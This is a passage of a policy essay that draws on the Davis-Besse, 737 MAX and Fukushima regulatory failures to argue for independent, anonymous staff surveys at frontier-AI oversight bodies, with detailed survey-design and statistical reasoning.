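The next day the head of the reactor office met the three who had voted for the order and asked whether they were comfortable with the outcome. They told him they did not feel strongly enough to file a DPO or a similar challenge then called a differing professional view. They may have felt some pressure from his question, but the Inspector General did not report any. They had already voted against the majority in front of their colleagues, so a survey question about fear of speaking up might not have identified a problem here.

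The Inspector General concluded that the decision stemmed "in large part" from a desire to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The Inspector General also found that staff had set too high a standard of proof. The NRC can act when it lacks reasonable assurance that a plant is safe, but many staff were unwilling to act without absolute proof of a violation. One senior official said the agency tried to make sure it would win if a company challenged it in court. But FirstEnergy's president had already told the head of the reactor office that the plant would close without an order if the NRC's experts remained unconvinced.

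The staff kept no record of who attended the meeting, how they voted or what analysis they relied on. When they briefed the commissioners' assistants two days later, they acknowledged that the plan did not explicitly meet four of the NRC's five principles for risk-informed decisions. The agency did not write up its reasons until a year later.

In a letter released with the NRC's *Notice to Editors* (2003), the five commissioners called four of the Inspector General's five findings "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". They accepted only that staff should have documented their reasons sooner and made sure they understood FirstEnergy's precautions. The commissioners argued that the experts had put safety first, that the NRC had always allowed plants to justify a later date, and that nobody at the agency knew about the corrosion when it made the decision.

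They were right about the cracks. FirstEnergy found 24 cracks in five of the plant's 69 nozzles, and only one ran around a nozzle, without going all the way through the wall. But the outcome does not prove that the decision was sound, and without records nobody can check how much the cost to FirstEnergy influenced it. The extension also kept the reactor running for nearly seven more weeks with a corroded lid. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*, the cavity that workers found during repairs was the size of a football. It had not caused an accident.

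An earlier failure inside the NRC is more directly connected to the corrosion. During a refuelling shutdown in 2000, an NRC resident inspector was shown a picture of rust and boric acid on the vessel lid, which is included in GAO (2004). The Inspector General held a second inquiry into that episode. Collins (2004), in *Response to Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry Case No. 03-02S*, agreed on behalf of the NRC's managers that the agency needed to improve how it identified and responded to such problems. The Inspector General's office agreed with him that the NRC had failed as an institution, but replied that the agency's remedies addressed boric acid and corrosion but not the underlying failures of communication.

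Even a regulator with an excellent culture can be misled, and FirstEnergy's staff shared the blame. An NRC investigation found that 11 Davis-Besse employees had given the agency incomplete and inaccurate information. In a letter to GAO, the NRC (2004) quoted its own review, which found that the agency might have discovered the damage "a few months sooner" with information it lacked in late 2001.

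The 2002 staff survey gave little hint of any of this, and no particular reason to investigate the reactor office, which had let the plant keep running. The Inspector General published it on 11 December, 19 days before the Davis-Besse inquiry. The contractor had interviewed staff in Region III, which oversees the plant, a month after workers found the cavity. Some interviewees that spring worried about the industry's influence, but nearly all the scores had risen since 1998. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General, the reactor office scored within about 4 points of the agency average in every category. Region III's scores tended to be lower, but none was significantly so.

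### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS, flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the model in March 2017 after delegating much of the checking to Boeing employees, as US law allows.

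FAA staff knew that MCAS existed, but many did not understand how dangerous it could be, so they could not have raised concerns about the danger even if they felt free to speak. According to documents in the House Transportation Committee's *Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) Records*, FAA test pilots made several dozen flights in 2016 with MCAS active. In January 2017 Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to delete MCAS from a document on pilot training, arguing that it operated far outside normal flying conditions. In its final report in September 2020, the committee blamed Boeing for withholding information and the FAA for grossly inadequate oversight.

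FAA specialists did speak up about the same aircraft's rudder cable. They thought that debris from a failing engine could cut the cable and cause a loss of control. Boeing said a redesign would be impractical and raised concerns about resources and its schedule. When the FAA drafted a paper giving Boeing a way to comply without a redesign, at least six specialists refused to concur. Committee staff heard that a joint refusal on this scale was virtually unprecedented. In January 2017 an FAA review panel found too little information to show that the design complied, and it found that two possible changes were practical. The FAA certified the aircraft two months later, and in June its managers upheld the disputed paper.

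The committee found a similar reversal on the Boeing 787. In February 2019 the FAA office overseeing Boeing rejected a change to the aircraft's lightning protection. Boeing apparently appealed, and FAA managers accepted the change a week later. The committee's leaders acknowledged that there might be reasonable explanations for both decisions. Neither issue caused the MAX crashes, but in both cases specialists objected and managers sided with the manufacturer.

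After the second crash, the FAA commissioned an assessment of safety culture in its aviation safety organisation, which certifies aircraft and oversees airlines. It hired the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit that does research for the US government. Between October 2019 and February 2020 MITRE interviewed 17 executives and union leaders, surveyed the workforce and held 25 focus groups in six cities. MITRE chose the 93 focus group participants at random from across the organisation, and all had agreed to take part. Bloomberg News' *FAA safety specialists say agency managers have pro-Boeing bias* (2020) reported the results on 7 August, the day a summary went to Congress.

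MITRE invited all 7,147 employees and managers to take the survey, and 1,814 replied. These were some of the results:

| Subject | Result |
|---|---:|
| Comfortable reporting safety concerns | 69% agreed |
| Front-line manager listens to safety concerns | 77% agreed |
| Appropriate action follows reported concerns | 49% agreed |
| Industry has an appropriate level of influence on safety decisions | 39% agreed |
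| Senior managers have to answer for their safety decisions | 37% agreed |
| FAA bases safety decisions on data regardless of outside pressure | 49% disagreed |
| Fear of retribution may keep employees from reporting | 34% said it was a factor |

The answers suggest that many employees could talk to their own manager but had doubts about what would happen further up. Focus group participants said formal punishment was extremely rare, but that people who raised safety issues too often might lose a promotion, get an unwanted assignment or be treated differently. They described an unwritten rule to be more "liberal-minded" about risk. They also said a company would go to senior FAA leaders or Congress when employees got in its way. MITRE concluded that the way senior leaders handled industry pressure was central to the FAA's problems.

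Opinions also varied within the organisation. In the part that certifies aircraft, 41 percent of respondents thought senior managers set a good example on safety, compared with 53 percent overall. Distrust of senior leaders was strongest in Seattle, near Boeing's main factories. Headquarters staff were more likely to think leaders were strongly committed to safety.

MITRE's figures are much less certain than its margin of error of about 2 percentage points suggests. That margin covers only chance variation, and three-quarters of the staff did not reply. If 39 percent of the 25 percent who replied thought the industry's influence was appropriate, the share among all staff could be anywhere from about 10 to 85 percent. A focus group participant said that some of the people MITRE invited had stayed away because they were afraid to speak out, but as in the NRC's surveys, the figures could be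 either too high or too low.

The survey's timing is also a problem, because by late 2019 the FAA had faced months of criticism over the crashes, which may have changed how employees saw earlier events. MITRE called its survey a baseline, so there were no earlier results to show whether staff felt the same way in 2016, when the FAA was still testing the aircraft.

FAA Administrator Steve Dickson told Congress that the agency was setting up a confidential system for employees to report safety concerns, according to Shepardson, a Reuters journalist. In December 2020 Congress required a yearly assessment of the culture of the FAA's aviation safety organisation. The National Academies' *Safety Culture* (2024), a chapter by an expert committee that reviews these assessments, describes the 2022 and 2023 surveys. In 2022 the FAA used a general questionnaire on workplace culture, and 30 percent of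 employees responded. Some did not see how the questions related to their work. In 2023 the FAA switched to questions about safety culture and asked each person 20 of them, chosen at random from more than 80. The response rate rose to 37 percent.

FAA officials told the committee that the 2023 results showed employees felt free to speak up without fear of retribution. That would be a large improvement in four years, but the FAA had changed the questions, most employees had again not replied, and the officials were interpreting their own agency's results.

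### Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and cut off its power, and three reactors melted down. The main regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission, chaired by the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa, to investigate the 2011 Fukushima Daiichi accident. In July 2012 the commission called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO. It concluded that the industry had captured the regulators, who served its interests instead of the public's. Both TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total loss of power. TEPCO did not protect the plant against this, and the regulators did not require it to.

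The commission found that TEPCO resisted new rules because they could have interrupted the running of its plants and weakened its position in lawsuits. It also found that the regulators were reluctant to demand more because they had firmly committed themselves to the idea that the plants were safe. This inaction is a different problem from a junior inspector being afraid to tell a manager about a hazard, because the institution already had the warning.

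The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) investigated the disaster and also found that the regulator's culture had contributed to it. The National Academies committee, drawing on a review by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, listed five weaknesses: too little independence from industry, a failure to act decisively on credible warnings, too few staff, too little technical competence, and complacency. A staff survey might detect some of these, especially a shortage of staff. Complacency is harder to detect because complacent employees will probably report that all is well.

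In the foreword to the English version of the commission's report, Kurokawa blamed ingrained habits such as a reluctance to question authority. Employees who share a habit may not notice it. Edgar Schein, whose theory of organisational culture is widely used, argued that a culture's deepest level consists of assumptions that people take for granted and cannot easily put into words. If he was right, surveys will be least informative about the most deeply rooted problems.

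### International guidance and research

Fukushima led nuclear organisations to pay more attention to regulators' own cultures. In 2016 the Nuclear Energy Agency, a body within the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), published five principles for a regulator's safety culture:

- Leaders at all levels put safety first.
- The culture promotes safety, cooperation and open communication.
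- All staff take responsibility for setting a good example.
- The regulator works systematically and considers safety as a whole.
- It keeps learning, improving and assessing itself.

The more detailed guidance calls for moral courage, a questioning attitude and ways for staff to disagree with regulatory decisions. The agency reasons that regulators who expect companies to have a good safety culture must understand and model one themselves. That is a good argument for consistency, but it doesn't prove that a better culture inside the regulator makes plants safer.

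The IAEA accepts the same reasoning. In 2020 it published ten traits of a healthy safety culture, which are similar to those in the NRC's 2011 policy statement and include freedom to raise concerns. But its guidance on self-assessment appears to recommend the same questionnaire for regulators and plant operators. The two need somewhat different questions because, for example, an operator has to plan dangerous work safely, while a regulator has to resist pressure from the companies it oversees.

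The National Academies committee noticed two gaps in the guidance. The Nuclear Energy Agency's principles do not directly address a regulator's independence or technical competence, and none of the proposed models, including a more recent one by researchers, directly covers whether a regulator is able and willing to act decisively against a hazard. The second gap is striking because, at Davis-Besse, the NRC did not issue an order that its staff had already drafted.

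Few researchers have tried to measure a regulator's safety culture. The main attempt the committee described was by Fleming, Harvey and Bowers in 2022. With the help of nuclear safety experts, they identified 11 aspects of a regulator's culture, including independence, moral courage and the freedom to speak up, and wrote a 71-item questionnaire. They tried it on 114 regulatory staff from several countries, recruited by convenience rather than at random.

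The researchers then used factor analysis, a statistical method that checks whether answers group together as the theory predicts. The results did not support six aspects that they considered important: leadership, independence, ethics and moral courage, decision making, cooperation between disciplines, and a questioning attitude. These aspects may still be important and measurable. The sample had fewer than two people for each question, which is very small for this method, and the researchers recommended a larger random sample. However, the questionnaire did not reliably measure some of the qualities that seemed to be lacking at Fukushima.

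Factor analysis can show that employees answer related survey questions consistently, but a separate test would be needed to show that regulators with better scores make better decisions. The committee called the field "nascent" and encouraged the FAA to study past regulatory failures and support further research. It thought that a survey was useful mainly for starting a conversation between managers and staff, and that the scores themselves mattered least.

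### Reasoning backwards from accidents

These cases make it plausible that a regulator's internal failings can endanger the public. The inquiries found that NRC staff demanded more proof than the law required, FAA managers overruled their specialists after a manufacturer objected, and Japan's regulators left a known risk unaddressed. Such failings are part of an organisation's culture if they recur, but the Davis-Besse inquiry looked mainly at a single decision.

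It is much harder to say how often a poor culture leads to harm. Investigators examined these regulators because something had gone wrong. They looked less closely at regulators with frightened staff and no accidents, or at well-run agencies that had a disaster anyway. After an accident, it is also easy to find an ignored memo or an overruled expert and conclude that the warning was obvious. The commissioners made a similar complaint about the Davis-Besse inquiry, and it has some merit.

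None of the cases shows that a staff survey would have given a useful warning. The NRC's 2002 survey and MITRE's assessment both came after the failures, and the inquiries into Fukushima relied on documents and testimony. The NRC's only earlier survey, in 1998, found low confidence in senior managers, but that result was for the whole agency and came more than three years before the Davis-Besse decision.

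The FAA provides the strongest case for surveys. If MITRE had asked the same questions in 2016, employees who certified Boeing's aircraft might have reported that managers gave in to the company, which could have prompted a closer look at the 737 MAX. But FAA managers had already received a more specific warning, six refusals to concur on the rudder cable, and went ahead anyway. That warning also concerned a different hazard from the one that caused the crashes.

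Major failures are so rare that even an excellent survey would give many false alarms. Suppose a poor culture triples a regulator's yearly chance of a major failure, from 1 to 3 percent. Even if a survey identified poor cultures perfectly, 97 out of 100 warnings would be followed by a year without a major failure. A bad result could therefore justify examining an office's recent decisions, but it could not predict a major failure.

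Researchers could learn more by comparing the NRC's survey results with smaller and more common failures. For example, they could check whether inspectors in regions with low scores later missed more defects that other inspectors or the plants found. Four regions and seven surveys provide only 28 observations, and differences between the regions' plants could distort the comparison, but it would directly test whether survey scores are related to the quality of the NRC's inspections.

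## The case for surveying the staff of an AI safety regulator

Governments are setting up bodies to oversee frontier AI (the most capable models), and much of the case for surveying the NRC's staff seems to apply to those bodies too. But this is an inference from nuclear power to AI, and the nuclear record supports some steps of the argument much better than others.

### Who oversees frontier AI

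The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information and access to models, require developers to reduce risks, fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover and have a model restricted or recalled. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the office prefers to start with technical discussions and may use these powers if the discussions are not enough. McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the office can also interview a developer's staff during an investigation.

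The EU AI Office had 145 staff in six teams in July, including 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The European Commission has proposed another 38 posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Even that may be too few. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

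The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release, but it is not a regulator and depends on developers' cooperation. In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, including no legal right to examine models, no power to halt their deployment and weak protection for whistleblowers (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026). The government is considering some new rules, for example on how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026).

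AISI's US counterpart, until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. It belongs to the Commerce Department and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The White House has also created a Super Intelligence Force, which has no statutory authority, according to Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026). Under the administration's plan, the industry may be allowed to set up its own body for safety standards, according to Daws's *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (2026).

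California and New York have gone further than the federal government. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, according to *New York RAISE Act*, an article on the payments news site The Paypers. In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives the reports and the Attorney General enforces the law. New York has given the work to an office in its Department of Financial Services.

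None of these bodies licenses models before release the way the NRC licenses reactors before they run, but that could change. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving the US government the power to block risky training in his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A body with that power would make decisions much like the NRC's, while a company waited impatiently for the answer.

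### The argument

The case for a staff survey rests on four premises:

1. A safety regulator can fail because it suppresses disagreement among its own staff.
2. Outsiders usually cannot see this happening.
3. An anonymous survey run by an independent office can reveal it.
4. AI regulators face pressures that tend to suppress disagreement.

An independent office should survey the staff of AI regulators if all four are true and the survey costs little compared with the failures it might help prevent.

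The accident record shows that a regulator can go wrong by overruling its specialists, but it is little evidence of how often this happens or how often fear is to blame. Disagreement may matter even more in AI oversight. A nuclear inspector can often compare a component with a written standard, but the UK has not defined which AI harms and risks are acceptable, according to the first gap listed by the Commons committee. Without an agreed threshold, the tester has to judge whether a result is alarming, and a manager can soften the conclusion without breaking any rule.

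Such conclusions are also hard for outsiders to check. CAISSI stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models that month but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Tucker's *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (2026) also found that many details of the testing process were confidential. In the UK, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to AISI's director on 7 September to press for a meeting it had requested almost two months earlier.

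Some of this secrecy is sensible, because publishing a detailed account of how a model could help someone build a weapon might be dangerous. But it removes a check that exists in the nuclear industry, where anyone can read the NRC's inspection reports and the agency sometimes releases the dissents too.

A survey can reveal fear among staff that doesn't show up in official complaints, as the NRC's surveys did. But none of those surveys is known to have given warning of a regulatory failure. The third premise is therefore well supported when it comes to detecting fear, but it is much more speculative that a survey would reveal a coming failure.

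### The pressures on AI regulators

Dependence on developers is clearest in the UK. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The White House had asked the frontier labs to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) wrote in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI regained access after 17 days, but warned that it could no longer take such access for granted. A tester at AISI, or the tester's manager, could reasonably wonder whether a harsh report would make the next model harder to obtain. The AI Office is in a stronger position because it can demand access by law.

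The labs also compete with regulators for staff. AISI has recruited many technical experts despite paying less than the private sector. Some presumably expect to work for a lab later, which would give them a reason not to offend the labs, though they also have less to fear from their own managers because they could find work elsewhere. A frustrated employee with a good outside offer may leave, and the regulator then loses both the employee and their objection.

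The evidence on movement between government and the labs is mostly about people at the top. AISI originated in a 2023 meeting between the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Sunak has since become a senior adviser to Anthropic. The official advice on that appointment, *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, calls him the driving force behind the 2023 AI Safety Summit, where he announced the institute. This does not show that AISI's testers are lenient. Figures on how many testers come from the labs or leave to join them would be much better evidence.

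Political pressure is strongest in the United States. In April CAISSI's director lost the job within days of being hired. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of CAISSI's parent institute took over temporarily (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). More recently, CAISSI officials were asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials who spoke to the Associated Press anonymously "to avoid repercussions for current staffers". Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the center's findings, while others think that being closer to the President could bring it prominence and money. Staff would know better than either group whether anyone had altered a finding.

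The AI Office faces pressure from abroad. After the EU announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". Meanwhile, researchers and campaign groups urged the Commission to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve". These pressures might make an AI Office employee hesitate to say that a model is dangerous, or that a colleague has exaggerated the danger, so a good survey would ask about both.

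Most of this pressure falls on leaders, and we can only infer that they pass it on to their staff. The fourth premise is therefore plausible for all these bodies, but it hasn't been proven for any of them. The case for a survey seems strongest at the AI Office, which can impose penalties and has enough staff for a survey to work well. CAISSI's staff appear to be under more pressure, but their findings are not binding.

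### Two surveys of a very small agency

The NRC's Inspector General has already surveyed the staff of an agency smaller than the AI Office, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB). The DNFSB advises the Secretary of Energy on safety at the government's defence nuclear sites, such as those that make nuclear weapons. It has 14 resident inspectors, according to DNFSB (2026). The Inspector General's office covers both the DNFSB and the NRC, and hired the same contractor to survey the staff of each.

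The details come from Towers Watson's *DNFSB 2015 Culture and Climate Survey* (2015) and the Office of the Inspector General's *2021 DNFSB Safety Culture and Climate Survey* (2021):

| | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Employees invited | 107 | 95 |
| Completed surveys | 79 | 78 |
| Response rate | 74% | 82% |
| Questions | 75 | 64 |
| Preparatory interviews | 6 | 6 |
| Focus groups | 2 | 3 |
| Change Management, percent favourable | 28% | 50% |
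| Ethics/Professionalism, percent favourable | 52% | 77% |

The surveys took modest work. In 2015 the contractor spoke to only 12 people before writing the questions, and employees had less than two weeks to answer them. In 2021 they had two and a half weeks. Both response rates were close to those at the NRC, so working in a small office does not seem to have discouraged people from responding.

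In the 2015 survey, 38 percent of the Board's employees planned to leave within a year, and fewer than half of the answers about leadership were favourable. The contractor found that the Board did significantly worse in five categories than companies that had been through upheavals such as bankruptcy or mass layoffs. Yet 94 percent of employees believed strongly in the Board's goals.

By January 2021, all 12 comparable categories had improved, six of them significantly. The leadership score rose by 28 points. The chairman, Bruce Hamilton, had resigned five months earlier, and in interviews staff described his acting successor as more trustworthy.

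But some problems with speaking up remained. Focus group participants generally felt able to raise issues, though some worried that people who did could get a reputation as troublemakers. Only half of survey respondents believed that employees could challenge traditional ways of doing things, a share well below the contractor's benchmarks.

The Board has also taken part in the government-wide staff survey. In 2023, 74 of its 107 eligible employees answered, or 69 percent, according to DNFSB's *2023 Annual Employee Survey (AES) Dashboard* (2023). A body of about 100 people can evidently answer repeated surveys, though it is less clear that it can do so anonymously.

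### Anonymity in a body of 150 people

Suppose an AI regulator has 150 employees, about as many as the AI Office, and 76 percent respond, as at the NRC in 2020. The survey would produce 114 responses (150 × 0.76). That is plenty for an overall result, but the contractor does not publish separate scores for groups of fewer than 10. At this response rate, a team needs about 14 members to reach 10 responses (10 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 13.2).

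| How the 150 people are divided | Average team size | Average answers per team | Separate scores? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 6 teams | 25 | 19 | For most teams |
| 12 teams | 12.5 | 9.5 | For about half at best |
| 20 teams | 7.5 | 5.7 | For few or none |

The AI Office's two largest known teams would be safely above the limit, with about 29 and 26 answers, but the small groups that test for a particular kind of risk probably would not be. A survey could therefore show that the safety team was unhappy, but not that the unhappiness was concentrated among the six people who test for biological risks. A body of 30 people would produce about 23 answers and should publish only the total.

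A minimum of 10 is not enough protection by itself, as the Board's 2015 survey illustrates. Towers Watson published scores for the whole agency, with 79 respondents, and for two offices with 13 and 58. That left eight people, too few to report separately. But anyone can estimate their combined score by subtraction. On Retention, which measures whether employees are thinking of leaving, the agency scored 47 percent and the two offices 62 and 45, so the other eight scored about

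(79 × 47 − 13 × 62 − 58 × 45) ÷ 8 ≈ 37 percent.

Rounding could make this estimate wrong by up to about 9 points, and it identifies no individual. Still, it nearly reveals the kind of result that the limit was supposed to keep private. To prevent this, the surveyor should publish a group's score only if the group and the remaining respondents each number at least 10. It should also ask for few personal details, because someone's team, grade and length of service may together identify them.

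Small numbers also make changes hard to detect. If two surveys of this body each had 114 respondents and scores of around 70 percent, a change would have to reach

1.96 × √[0.7 × 0.3 × (1/114 + 1/114)] ≈ 0.12,

or 12 points, to be statistically significant. At the NRC, a change of less than 3 points was enough. The same formula gives about 14 points for the Board, which fits its results, because the six significant improvements ranged from 15 to 28 points. The true margin is smaller when most of the workforce answers, but a survey of a small regulator will clearly miss gradual decline.

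Statistical significance matters much less for a question about events. If six of the 114 respondents (5 percent) report suffering reprisal for raising a concern, those are six possible cases in an office where most people probably know one another. An inspector could ask employees to come forward in confidence without waiting for a trend.

### Other objections

Internal culture matters even at AI bodies that mostly test and advise, though perhaps less than at a licensing agency. AISI has no power to block a model, so managers who softened a finding would not be approving one. But advisers have little to offer except their judgement. The Safety Board cannot order the Department of Energy to do anything either, and in 2020 some of its leaders said that recent events had reduced its ability to influence the department. Developers and ministers may also rely on a reassuring test result that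 some of the testers did not believe.

A more damaging objection is that these surveys mostly measure morale. The Board's results support this objection, because scores on diversity, communication and the quality of work all rose significantly after an unpopular chairman left. So many separate aspects of the agency are unlikely to have improved that much independently.

But morale does not explain all of the survey results. In 2015 the Board's employees strongly supported its mission and rated their supervisors highly while giving its leaders poor marks, and in 2021 doubts about challenging established practice remained despite the general improvement. Answers about specific events also depend less on morale than answers about trust. An unhappy employee may well exaggerate when asked whether managers are open to criticism, but is less likely to invent an occasion when a manager told them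 to delete a finding.

Managers can also ignore the results. In 2015 the contractor advised the Board to create a safe, perhaps anonymous, way for employees to raise concerns with its leaders. Nearly six years later it advised the Board to evaluate how employees could safely do so. In November 2023 the Inspector General still ranked organisational culture first among the Board's challenges (Barber, 2023, *Organizational ‘culture’ challenges remain at DNFSB, Inspector General finds*). By 2025, though, the Board had dealt with all but a few of the recommendations outsiders had made about its culture over the previous decade (Exchange Monitor, 2025, *DNFSB makes agency fixes, but needs members, GAO finds*).

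A regulator's opponents might use the results more than its managers do. A company contesting a fine could quote a survey in which staff said that politics influenced the office's decisions, and a government that wanted to cut the office could cite its low morale. Members of Congress used fear among NRC staff against the agency's chairman in 2012. This is a real drawback, and it might tempt loyal employees to give kinder answers than they believe. Publishing the results every two years, alongside the previous ones, would reduce the problem because routine results are harder to present as a scandal. If many enforcement staff did think that politics was deciding cases, the public would have a strong claim to know.

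Better whistleblower protection might do more good than a survey, because it can give an employee a remedy and an anonymous questionnaire cannot. However, current efforts concentrate on the companies. The AI Office's new Whistleblower Tool is for people who work with AI providers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). EU officials have their own whistleblowing rules, but such rules are mainly for reporting wrongdoing, whereas an evaluator who thinks colleagues have underestimated a model's abilities usually has a professional disagreement to report.

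A government that can't both survey staff and legally protect whistleblowers should probably start with legal protection, since learning that people are afraid does little good if they remain unprotected. But the two work best together, because a low number of whistleblower reports could mean that nothing is wrong or that nobody trusts the system, and a survey is one of the few ways to find out which.

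### Designing the survey

A legislature should set the schedule by law. The NRC's survey appears to have lapsed because nobody was required to hold it. The Board's surveys were nearly six years apart, and what its staff described as "a few turbulent years" under its former leadership fell almost entirely between them. Congress already requires a yearly assessment of culture in the part of the FAA that certifies aircraft. For a small AI body, a survey every two years would probably be enough, with an extra one after a major reorganisation or change of leadership.

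Someone outside the regulator should run the survey. The US Commerce Department's Inspector General could commission one for CAISI. The National Audit Office, which audits government departments for Parliament, could do it for AISI, and the European Court of Auditors could do it for the AI Office. These auditors might need new powers or money. The law should also bar any contractor that earns significant income from AI developers from running the survey, because employees who hope to work for those developers would worry about who could see their answers.

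The questionnaire could be much shorter than the Board's 64 questions. Its core should be the question that the NRC never put to its whole workforce, whether the employee has personally experienced reprisal, with a follow-up on whether they reported it. AI regulators also need a few questions of their own:

- In the past year, has anyone asked you to change or leave out a finding for reasons you did not consider technical?
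- Have you kept a concern to yourself because a developer might withdraw access or cooperation?
- Have you held back doubts about a colleague's warning because you thought they would be unwelcome?
- If you disagreed with a published assessment, would you know how to challenge it?

The surveyor should try these questions on a few employees first. One of the five questions in the Board's 2021 safety index concerned nuclear security, which is outside the Board's mission, and the contractor didn't recommend dropping it until after employees had answered it. A space for comments is also worth including, since 48 of the Board's 78 respondents used theirs. In a small office, colleagues may recognise one another's writing, so the surveyor should publish themes, as the Board's contractor did, and not show managers the original comments.

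The surveyor should publish the shares of favourable, unfavourable and unsure answers to every question for the whole organisation, as well as category averages. Ten other countries have set up organisations similar to AISI and could use the same questions. This would give each a benchmark from people doing comparable work, which the NRC never had for its questions on dissent. Organisations too small to report alone could also publish combined results.

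The head of the regulator should then have to reply in public, within perhaps 90 days, to a short list of the worst results. The reply should say what the regulator will do about each one, who is responsible, and when it will be done. The regulator could reject a suggestion but should have to give a reason. The next survey would show whether employees had noticed any difference.

The best time to start surveying staff is before a failure. MITRE's survey of FAA staff came only after the 737 MAX crashes. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers four months ago. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups that urged the Commission to use those powers, told Soares that the first three to six months "are likely to set the tone for years". A survey now would record what the staff think before the office has many past decisions to defend.
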